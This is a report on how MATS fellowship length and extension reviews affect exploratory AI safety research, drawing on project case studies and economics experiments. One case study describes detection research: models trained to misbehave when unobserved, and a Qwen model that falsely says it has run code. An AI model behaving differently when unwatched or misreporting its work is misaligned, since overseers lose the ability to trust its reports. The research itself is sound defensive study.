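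A cutoff study also measures the effect only on people who barely got a place. An organizer of a different program argued that most of the benefit comes from a few exceptional participants, whom such a study would hardly cover. The auditor thought those people were also the most likely to succeed without help. Even if both are right, which is possible, the effect on the strongest fellows would still be unknown.

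### Project types and a comparison group

Even a very good study of jobs and publications could miss the problem that critics describe, because if a program pushed fellows toward quick, publishable projects, they might publish more and get hired sooner, which would look like success. To measure the effect on research itself, researchers would also have to record what kinds of projects fellows chose and when they committed to them.

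The evaluations don't classify projects as exploratory or hypothesis-driven. In winter 2023–24, MATS sorted symposium talks by subject and found that 52% involved interpretability. But the subject doesn't show which kind of research a fellow did, since an interpretability talk can report either ten weeks of browsing through latents or a single test planned in the first week.

MATS could probably use documents it already has to check whether its review of research plans puts exploration at a disadvantage. Two people who didn't know the grades could read old plans and record whether each one stated a claim to test, how long the fellow expected to explore, and when the first clear result was due. Lower grades for exploratory plans than for other plans from fellows with similar mentor ratings would suggest such a disadvantage.

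The same coding could help measure the effect of program length. The summer 2026 term lasted 12 weeks and the autumn term 10, so MATS could compare projects from mentors who took part in both. With 100 projects from each term, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the exploratory share from 50% to 30%. It would probably miss a fall to 45%, and a two-week difference may be too small to change much. Comparing these terms with the Residency would cover a wider range of lengths, but Residents will have far more experience than most fellows.

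None of this would show what fellows would have worked on without a program. For that, MATS could ask people on its waiting list what they did during the same months, which other projects they considered and why they dropped them. Their answers would need some interpretation, since people without a stipend, a mentor or much computing power may also choose quick projects, but for different reasons than fellows do.

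## Projects followed from first observation to tested claim

The posts and papers from a single project sometimes show when a fellow noticed something odd or settled on a hypothesis, which surveys don't. Several MATS projects are documented well enough to follow in order, including the mistakes.

### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, report a discovery they made by accident during two months at MATS, then called SERI MATS. They were building a tool that searches for the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen output. The search works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. While studying how these are arranged, they grouped the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share into clusters and looked up the token nearest each cluster's center.

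The same few tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", kept turning up, and they had nothing to do with the clusters. Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that these tokens were the closest to the origin, where every number in the embedding is zero, but this was wrong. They then guessed that many of them were among the closest to the average of all the embeddings, which held up at first.

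Web searches for the strings found little, so they tried ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A GPT-3 model responded to other tokens on the list with evasions, unrelated words or insults.

Rumbelow and Watkins could now test specifically which tokens these models were unable to repeat. They asked the GPT-3 model to repeat all 50,257 and discarded the ones it got right. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. About 133 of these were "truly weird", or roughly one in every 380 tokens in the vocabulary. Many of the rest were fragments of words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT turned into "physics". Testing the whole vocabulary let them measure how common the problem was, which they couldn't have done from a handful of examples.

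*SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) added a comparison with ordinary text. Three other models received three examples of a string followed by its repetition, then a new string to repeat.

| Model | Odd tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated | Where the odd tokens tend to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 | Close to the average embedding |
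| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 | Far from it |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | Close to it |

The comparison with nonsense strings is the most useful because it rules out the possibility that models have trouble with any unfamiliar string. The second guess, about position, held up less well. In GPT2-xl the odd tokens were the farthest from the average, and even in GPT2-small some of them, such as "inventoryQuantity", were among the farthest. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether being close to the average makes a token harder to repeat. The table fits that idea, but it can't rule out other explanations because it covers only three models, which also differ in size and training.

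Rumbelow and Watkins could partly explain the behavior. The tokens came from raw web text, while the models were trained on more heavily curated text, so a model might rarely have seen some of its own tokens. Readers of the post traced several of the strings to users of a Reddit forum where people count upward, one number per comment. One reader said that a 2019 paper had already described a method like the prompt search, the part of the project that Rumbelow and Watkins had planned. The two had also reported that the odd tokens made GPT-3 give varying answers at a setting that should always produce the same one. Another reader replied that this happens with ordinary prompts too, so the finding needed a baseline.

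Later work mostly supported the explanation. *Fishing for Magikarp*, by Land and Bartolo, describes glitch tokens as tokens in a model's vocabulary that are nearly or entirely absent from its training, and presents methods for finding them automatically. It is less clear why the tokens were so rare. One later investigator thinks most of them were not deliberately excluded from the training data.

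The first post appeared on February 5, 2023, after two months of work, so the main finding almost certainly came within the main term. Nine days later, ChatGPT seemed to have been fixed. MATS lists the post with 18 citations, but it was once among the ten most highly rated posts on LessWrong, so the citation count leaves out much of the project's influence.

### Sparse autoencoders on language models

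The fellow who worked on sparse autoencoders in summer 2023 began with an existing hypothesis, called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a neural network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the activations, as long as only a few concepts are active at once. This would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

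Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had tried to find these directions with an autoencoder. It turns a list of activations x into a list of components c, most of them zero, and uses the components to build an approximation x̂ of the original list. During training it minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the components).

The first term is the approximation error. The second pushes most components to zero, and α sets how strongly. The method worked on simulated data, where Sharkey's team knew the correct directions, but worked poorly on real models.

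*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, published in the lead-up to the MATS program, began the follow-up with a replication on simulated data. About two weeks later, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* extended the work to a tiny language model that took about nine hours to train. Logan Riggs and a collaborator found that strange diagonal lines in the original charts came from the way Sharkey's team had scaled the penalty. Many of the components looked meaningful, but the two wrote that they couldn't say anything significant until they had compared the components with single neurons and other techniques. They expected this to cost a few thousand dollars in language-model queries, so they asked for funding.

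OpenAI provided credits. *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* reported the comparison in mid-July 2023, about a week into the program's research phase. GPT-4 read five passages that strongly activated a component and described what the component responded to. GPT-3.5 used that description to predict the component's activity on ten more passages, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. The component's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

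In the first test, which used the activations inside one of the model's layers, the learned components scored higher than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical techniques. But the learned components had a threshold that filtered out weak activity, and the baselines didn't. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers removed the threshold from the learned components and, separately, added one to the neurons and random directions. The learned components still scored higher.

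The second test used the residual stream, the activations that pass from one layer to the next. This time the learned components scored no higher than single dimensions. The researchers then scored the strongly activating passages and the random passages separately, and the learned components beat every baseline on both. They concluded that the combined score was misleading. Some dimensions stay active throughout a passage, such as a passage full of numbers. A description like "numbers" can distinguish that passage from a random one, even if it doesn't help predict which tokens within the passage matter.

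This explanation is plausible, but changing the measure after a disappointing result is risky, because people look less hard for flaws in a measure that gives the answer they want. The paper that followed, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), provides a check because it returned to the combined score, using 150 components from each method. In the early layers, the learned components now clearly beat the baselines, so the result no longer depended on splitting the score. By layer 4 they were about level with the best alternative, and in the final layer they barely beat the baselines. Single dimensions no longer scored higher than random directions, possibly because the researchers had started treating negative activations as zero.

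Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the components affected what a model did. They used unfinished sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the natural next word is "Bob". To change the model's answer by a given amount, they had to edit fewer of the learned components than of the components from a standard technique. But the autoencoder lost a lot of information. When they replaced one layer's activations in a small model with the autoencoder's approximation, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly like going from choosing among 25 equally likely next tokens to choosing among 40.

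The paper appeared in September 2023, the month the main phase ended. MATS deserves only part of the credit. Hoagy Cunningham is the only author who lists it as an affiliation, and the replications had given the project a head start. On October 4, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which used the same kind of autoencoder on a one-layer model. Trenton Bricken had already replicated the simulated-data experiment before the MATS program began. Without the fellow's work, the field would probably still have had much the same method a few weeks later.

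Later research weakened one part of the evidence by showing that sparse autoencoders trained on untrained models, whose weights are random, do about as well on common quality measures as those trained on real models. Cunningham and colleagues had compared their components with random directions in a trained model, but not with components from an untrained one. An autoencoder took less than an hour to train on one GPU, so this control would have been fairly quick, apart from the scoring. The experiment on Alice and Bob doesn't depend on those scores.

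Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the components found by sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than the alternatives. Google DeepMind was later disappointed mostly with how well sparse autoencoders detected known concepts. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for keeping the method for exploration. A project can therefore test its hypothesis properly without settling whether the method is worth years of further work.

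### Hidden behaviors and limited finetuning

Boyd Kane's team started without a hypothesis and spent about five of its 12 weeks in early 2026 exploring. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, Kane describes how the team dropped ideas. Every Thursday the fellows met with their mentors, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, for just under an hour to go through the week's experiments and plan the next ones. Kane found these meetings extremely useful, though he sometimes learned that he had spent a full day on something that was never going to work. Two other ideas were good, but he learned from casual conversations at dinner that people elsewhere were already pursuing them. He thinks he would have followed both into dead ends without those conversations.

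Kane doesn't name the eventual project in that account, but the people and the cohort match those of *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). The paper addresses the problem that a model may misbehave only in situations that safety testers don't think to try.

The idea built on *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full finetuning. Such a small change can hardly teach a model much, so it probably brings out abilities the model already has. Elizabeth Donoway, the paper's first author, advised Kane's team, which asked whether behavior works the same way. The team hypothesized that a model with a hidden tendency would pick up the behavior even when training could change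 only a few parameters, while a model without that tendency would need more parameters to be trained.

To test this, they finetuned models on blatant examples of a behavior. They trained a small set of added parameters and let only a random fraction p of them change. They then calculated

R = (behavior score with fraction p) / (behavior score when all the added parameters can change).

If R is close to 1, limited training brought out the behavior about as well as full training did. If R is close to 0, limited training brought out almost none of the behavior.

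The team began with a case they could control. They trained five small models to misbehave, for example by agreeing with bad reasoning or leaving out an obvious danger, when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. They also trained five matching models that always behaved well. The team tried ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers from each model per attack, but could not tell the two groups apart. They could with limited finetuning, and they moved on to more realistic models.

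| Models tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five models with a trained-in hidden behavior | Matching models without it | All five showed more of the behavior at p = 5% |
| The same five models | Their response to one another's behaviors | Correct behavior stood out in four of five |
| Seven models that another team had built | The original model | Differences clearest at p = 10% to 20% |
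| Gemma 3 27B, which can express apparent distress in long conversations | Two models that don't | Gemma stood out at p = 15% to 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes falsely says it has run code | The same model on two other bad behaviors | At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for false statements and 0.00 for both others |

The exception in the second row was laziness, meaning doing only part of a list of tasks. None of the five models learned it well from limited finetuning, including the one that already showed this behavior.

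The Qwen result is the most convincing because nobody had planted the behavior for the experiment. Another team had discovered it through a large automated prompt search, which found no prompts that made Qwen lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. But safety training discourages both behaviors, so Qwen may have resisted learning them because of that training rather than because it lacked the tendency. A similar experiment with Gemma included answering in Greek as a comparison behavior, which safety training has no obvious reason to discourage. Gemma needed fewer parameters to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek.

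The choice of p is a bigger practical problem. If p is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, every model learns the behavior, so the difference disappears. Even for Gemma's distress, 5% was enough in one experiment, while another needed 15% to 25%, so someone testing a new model wouldn't know which value to trust. Kane and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a real behavior, and that testers need to know which behavior to look for.

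The work continued past the main term, which ended in March. Kane and his teammate submitted a paper to NeurIPS that spring, and Kane continued in the extension because he wanted stronger results. The Qwen experiment used a catalog of behaviors published in July, so it came at least three months after the main term. The November version includes thanks to its reviewers for feedback that significantly improved the paper. A fellow who had to stop in week 12 would have had a promising method but would not yet have run its most persuasive test.

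### Traces of narrow finetuning

A project from an earlier MATS extension shows why the realistic tests mattered. Researchers often study misbehavior in models they have deliberately finetuned to have one specific flaw, as Kane's team did with its first five models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examines what this kind of training does to a model's activations. Julian Minder and Clément Dumas already had experience with this type of question from leading the comparison of base and chat models with crosscoders.

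The researchers ran a model and its finetuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, recorded the activations at the first five tokens of each, and averaged the differences between the two versions. The text was unrelated to the finetuning, which in one case had taught the model false facts about baking cakes. They then translated the average differences into tokens and added them back into the finetuned model to see how they affected its writing. From these results, an AI agent could work out what the finetuning had been for.

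That helps anyone trying to detect this sort of training but makes the models less useful as test cases. If narrow finetuning leaves marks on unrelated text, a detection method might succeed because of those marks and then fail on a model that acquired the same flaw during broader training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* therefore warns that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins. The warning applies to the first three rows of the table for Kane's project, but not to Gemma and Qwen.

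Minder and colleagues posted the result in September 2025, during the extension of MATS's seventh program, and published a fuller paper in October. As with the Qwen test, fellows used the extra months to question a method or a test case as well as to finish writing.

### What the successful projects leave out

The glitch-token project went from first observation to main result within one term but left much of the explanation for readers to work out. The autoencoder project finished near the end of a term because other people had supplied the hypothesis and the replications were already done. Kane's team began with an open search and needed the extension. These few cases suggest that a term of about three months is long enough to find something new or to test a well-prepared claim, but seldom to do both thoroughly.

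These projects don't show how often fellows manage either. Only a handful of the hundreds of researchers MATS has supported worked on them. There would be a few famous examples to choose from whether one project in five went this well or one in fifty.

It is also hard to tell from published results how a project began. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, who included two MATS fellows, finetuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as though it were the 19th century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A researcher could get the same result by accident or by deliberately looking for odd side effects of training.

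Failed attempts leave even less evidence. Kane and colleagues report using about 541 GPU-hours for the experiments in their paper, including 993 short runs on the first five models and their controls. That total doesn't include work on ideas they abandoned. Kane had underestimated how much compute research requires, and would like papers to also report the compute used in early experiments.

Some researchers describe their failures, but usually only after putting a lot of work into them. One 2024 MATS participant spent about a year on a startup meant to automate safety research, and later wrote that it hadn't worked out because they had tried to do too much with too little. When another researcher published a list of abandoned projects, a commenter pointed out that each had a write-up and code, which is more than most failed projects get. The commenter was more curious about projects abandoned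 earlier. A project that a fellow rejected in the first week because it wouldn't fit into the term would be even harder to find.

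## Studies of deadlines and tolerance for failure in other research

Nobody has run an experiment that gives some alignment fellows a longer term than others. The nearest evidence comes from economists, who have studied related questions in a laboratory, among biologists and in a survey of professors. Several of these studies focus more on what happens to people if their first attempts fail than on how much time they have.

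### Why a contract might tolerate early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who can succeed or fail in each of two periods. In each period the worker can shirk, use a familiar method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance is unknown. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, it is probably better than the familiar one.

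Suppose a familiar method works half the time, and a new method has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. A worker who uses the familiar method twice can expect 1 success. A worker who tries the new method first, and switches to the familiar one only if it fails, can expect 0.4 successes in the first period and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 in the second, or 1.1 in total. Exploring therefore produces more successes overall, but fewer in the first period (0.4 compared with 0.5).

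The timing of rewards therefore matters. If only first-period successes earn a bonus, the familiar method does better, 0.5 to 0.4. If every success earns the same bonus, exploring does better by 0.1, which may not make up for the extra effort of learning a new method. If only second-period successes earn it, exploring does better, 0.7 to 0.5.

Manso's best contract for exploration pays nothing for an early success alone but pays something for a late success even after an early failure, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The contract even pays for an early failure when that failure is better evidence that the worker tried something new than two successes in a row would be.

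The employer also has to make this promise in advance. Under a series of short contracts, motivating exploration costs the employer more and is sometimes impossible, while familiar work costs the same. The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages shirking but also makes the familiar method safer, so it can help or hurt. Exploration requires feedback because the worker has to know whether the first attempt worked before choosing the next one.

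Manso assumes that the employer sees only results. The better the employer can observe the work, the more the reward can depend on the work rather than the results. Mentors see their fellows' work every week, so fellows may need less protection from the consequences of failure than Manso's model implies.

### The lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory on people who ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, participants chose a location, a price, a color, and the amounts of lemon and sugar, from more than six million combinations. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked fairly well in the business district and said that the manager had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so people who moved there usually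 lost money at first.

Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different payment schemes. One group got a fixed wage, another got half of all profits, and a third got half of the profits from the last ten rounds only. Two more groups had the third scheme, but the experiment would end after ten rounds if their profits so far were below a threshold. People could reach this threshold without leaving the business district. One of these two groups would receive compensation if the experiment ended early.

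| Payment | Rounds spent away from the business district, first half | Ended at the school | Best profit in any round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | About 60% | 128 |
| Half of all profits | 51% | About 40% | 117 |
| Half of later profits | 82% | About 80% | 145 |
| Half of later profits, with threat | 47% | 45% | 126 |
| Half of later profits, with threat and compensation | 59% | 65% | 134 |

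The last two columns exclude people whose experiment ended early. When Ederer and Manso looked at everyone's location after ten rounds, the compensated group no longer did clearly better than the group without compensation, but the harm from the threat itself was still clear.

People under the threat were less likely to leave the business district, and those who did leave gave up sooner. In the first ten rounds, they were about 2.4 times as likely to end a spell of exploration at any given point as people with the same pay and no threat. The effect was strongest among people who disliked risk. A short fellowship could similarly affect which project fellows choose and when they stop exploring.

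Only 18% of people under the uncompensated threat missed the threshold, because most of them avoided risk. A review can therefore influence people's choices even if few of them fail it. MATS rejects only about 20% of the fellows who apply for an extension, but that figure doesn't measure how many chose a safer project to avoid rejection.

Fellows receive a fixed stipend, much like the fixed-wage group, but participants in that group gained nothing from doing well. Most fellows want a job or an extension, which gives them a reason to do well in the end. The fixed-wage group explored a fair amount but not very systematically. Only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the group paid for later profits.

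Tolerance for failure can also be wasteful. In a second experiment, 30 people chose between a gold mine with known odds and one that was either rich or empty. When the uncertain mine had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 people tried it first if they were paid only for the second round, compared with 9 if they were paid for both. When the chance was 5%, paying only for the second round led 17 people to do nothing in the first, and the employer's expected profit was lower than with pay for both rounds. A beginner's own ideas may often be closer to the 5% case, which is a reason for mentors to suggest projects.

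A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University began repeating the lemonade experiment in March 2025. The registration, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, lists the study as ongoing, with a planned finish in April 2026. The study covers the three basic payment schemes but not the threat of early termination, the part most like a midterm review.

### Howard Hughes investigators

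In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third, had strong evidence within four years that it worked, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. He later said that his funding would have ended abruptly if the evidence had come too late.

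*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells this story and asks whether scientists explore more when failure is less dangerous. It studies 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appointed between 1993 and 1995. Most received five years of funding that was likely to be renewed. The institute funds people instead of specific projects, and continues funding them for two years after ending an appointment. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a project with defined deliverables, and is hard to renew after a failure.

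The institute is fairly lenient at the first review. It ended 15.5% of appointments then, compared with 28% at the second review, and a scientist's recent achievements clearly affected the decision only at the second.

Hughes appoints people who are already very successful, so Azoulay and colleagues needed an equally successful comparison group. They started with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, most of whom depended on NIH grants. They gave more weight to those who most resembled Hughes investigators in career age, gender, degree, type of laboratory, earlier funding and number of highly cited papers. After dropping 49 people who had no good match, they compared how each group's output changed once the Hughes appointments began.

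Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison. They published 55% more papers in the top 5% by citations and 97% more in the top 1%. Their topics also changed more. The keywords on their earlier and later papers overlapped about 10% less than those of the prize winners.

They also had 35% more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues define as papers that ranked below the scientist's least cited earlier paper. This fits the idea that they took more risks, but if their total output rose by 39%, flops may not have become a larger share of it. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different statistical methods.

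These results are mainly relevant to the choice of project. They can't isolate the effect of longer funding, because Hughes investigators also got more money, more freedom, better feedback and more prestige. The investigators didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The institute may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new anyway, although the matching makes this less likely.

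The two groups published at similar rates for three years, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. Machine-learning experiments are much faster than work with mice, but an evaluation that stopped after 18 months, as one auditor proposed for fellowships, would have missed this effect.

### Longer grants in a survey

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 professors at about 150 US institutions about a hypothetical grant. They randomly varied its length from 2 to 10 years and its value from $100,000 to $2 million to separate the effects of the two. Each professor chose the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five: taking more risks, working faster, trying less familiar topics, enlarging current projects, or making results more reliable.

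Doubling the length of a grant reduced the share of professors who chose speed by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 36%. Going from 2 years to 10 would reduce it by only about 9 points. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on those without tenure. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors may face performance reviews too soon for a longer grant to make much difference.

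A fellow who needs a paper for job or PhD applications in December similarly has reason to want quick results, whether the fellowship ends in August or the following March. A longer fellowship might therefore help only if employers and universities also judged the work later.

The survey also gives only indirect evidence about the quality of results. Few professors chose reliability, and the length of the grant had no clear effect on how many did. Because everyone had to choose two changes, the answers show professors' priorities but not how much their work would improve. Professors may also behave differently with a real grant, and only about 3% of those invited completed the survey.

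Professors didn't seem to find time very scarce. On average, they would give up about $57,000 of a $780,000 grant to have an extra year to spend the rest. But professors have salaries, and many have other funding. A fellow whose stipend ends when the program does would probably value the extra time more.

### Racing to publish

Researchers also hurry because someone else might publish first. In Hill and Stein's model (*Race to the Bottom*, 2025), scientists choose how long to keep improving a project, knowing that each extra month increases the risk that a rival will beat them. Important questions attract the most rivals, so scientists rush those projects the most.

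Hill and Stein tested this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, includes objective measures of each one's quality. Structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and researchers completed them faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

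Of the three effects of a short term, this is most like poor presentation of results. The difference is that a rushed protein structure is less accurate, whereas a fellow who leaves out a baseline may have done the experiment properly but described it badly. The study is also relevant to stopping too soon, since scientists in a race give a project less time to mature.

Being beaten to publication may matter less than researchers fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams whose rivals published first were only 2.6% less likely to publish their own work. They received less attention than the winners, but still received some. Boyd Kane's MATS team dropped two good ideas after hearing that others were pursuing them. That was probably sensible in the first weeks of a project, when the team had little to lose by switching, but a fellow with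 two months of results might do better to finish carefully.

### Whether this applies to fellowships

The clearest experimental result comes from the lemonade stand, where the large differences came from which results counted and what happened after a bad start. Every group expected to have 20 rounds, apart from the two under threat. The survey varied only length and found small effects. The Hughes program changed both length and how early results were treated, and had large effects. Together these results suggest that a program could encourage exploration by changing its midterm review, even if it kept the same number of weeks.

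The studies disagree about whether more money leads researchers to try new topics. Hughes investigators had more money and changed direction more, but professors offered a larger hypothetical grant were more likely to say they would expand their current projects and less likely to say they would try unfamiliar ones. The results may differ because Hughes encourages its investigators to change direction, which an ordinary large grant may not do. Professors may also be poor at predicting their own behavior.

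The survey found no clear benefit to quality from longer grants, while Hill and Stein found that competition clearly harmed it. These findings can both be true because a longer grant doesn't slow rivals down. A fellow working on a crowded topic would have reason to rush even in a two-year post such as the MATS Residency.

Fellows differ from the people in these studies in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effects. Many have a mentor who chooses the research direction, so the mentor's incentives may influence the choice of project more than the fellow's do. Fellows are also there to learn, so an abandoned idea that would be a loss in the lemonade stand study may be good practice for them, provided someone helps them understand why it failed. But a fellow has less to fall back on than a Hughes investigator, who has a university post and two more years of funding after a failed review.

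MATS could give fellows some of that protection by offering a few months' stipend to those who don't get an extension. In the lemonade experiment, the compensation was a little under half of what a typical participant would have earned in the second half. The same share of a six-month MATS stipend would be about $20,000.

MATS could also test the effect of the review directly. At the start of a term, it could promise an extension to a random half of a 120-person cohort, regardless of their plan and poster. People who didn't know which fellows had the promise could then classify the projects. With 60 fellows in each group, MATS would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference in the share of exploratory projects. The threat of early termination made a 35-point difference in the lemonade stand experiment, but the contrast between the groups would be milder at MATS. If a fifth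 of the promised extensions went to people MATS would normally have turned down, their six months of extra stipends would cost about $550,000. Mentors would also have to agree in advance to keep fellows they might not otherwise endorse.
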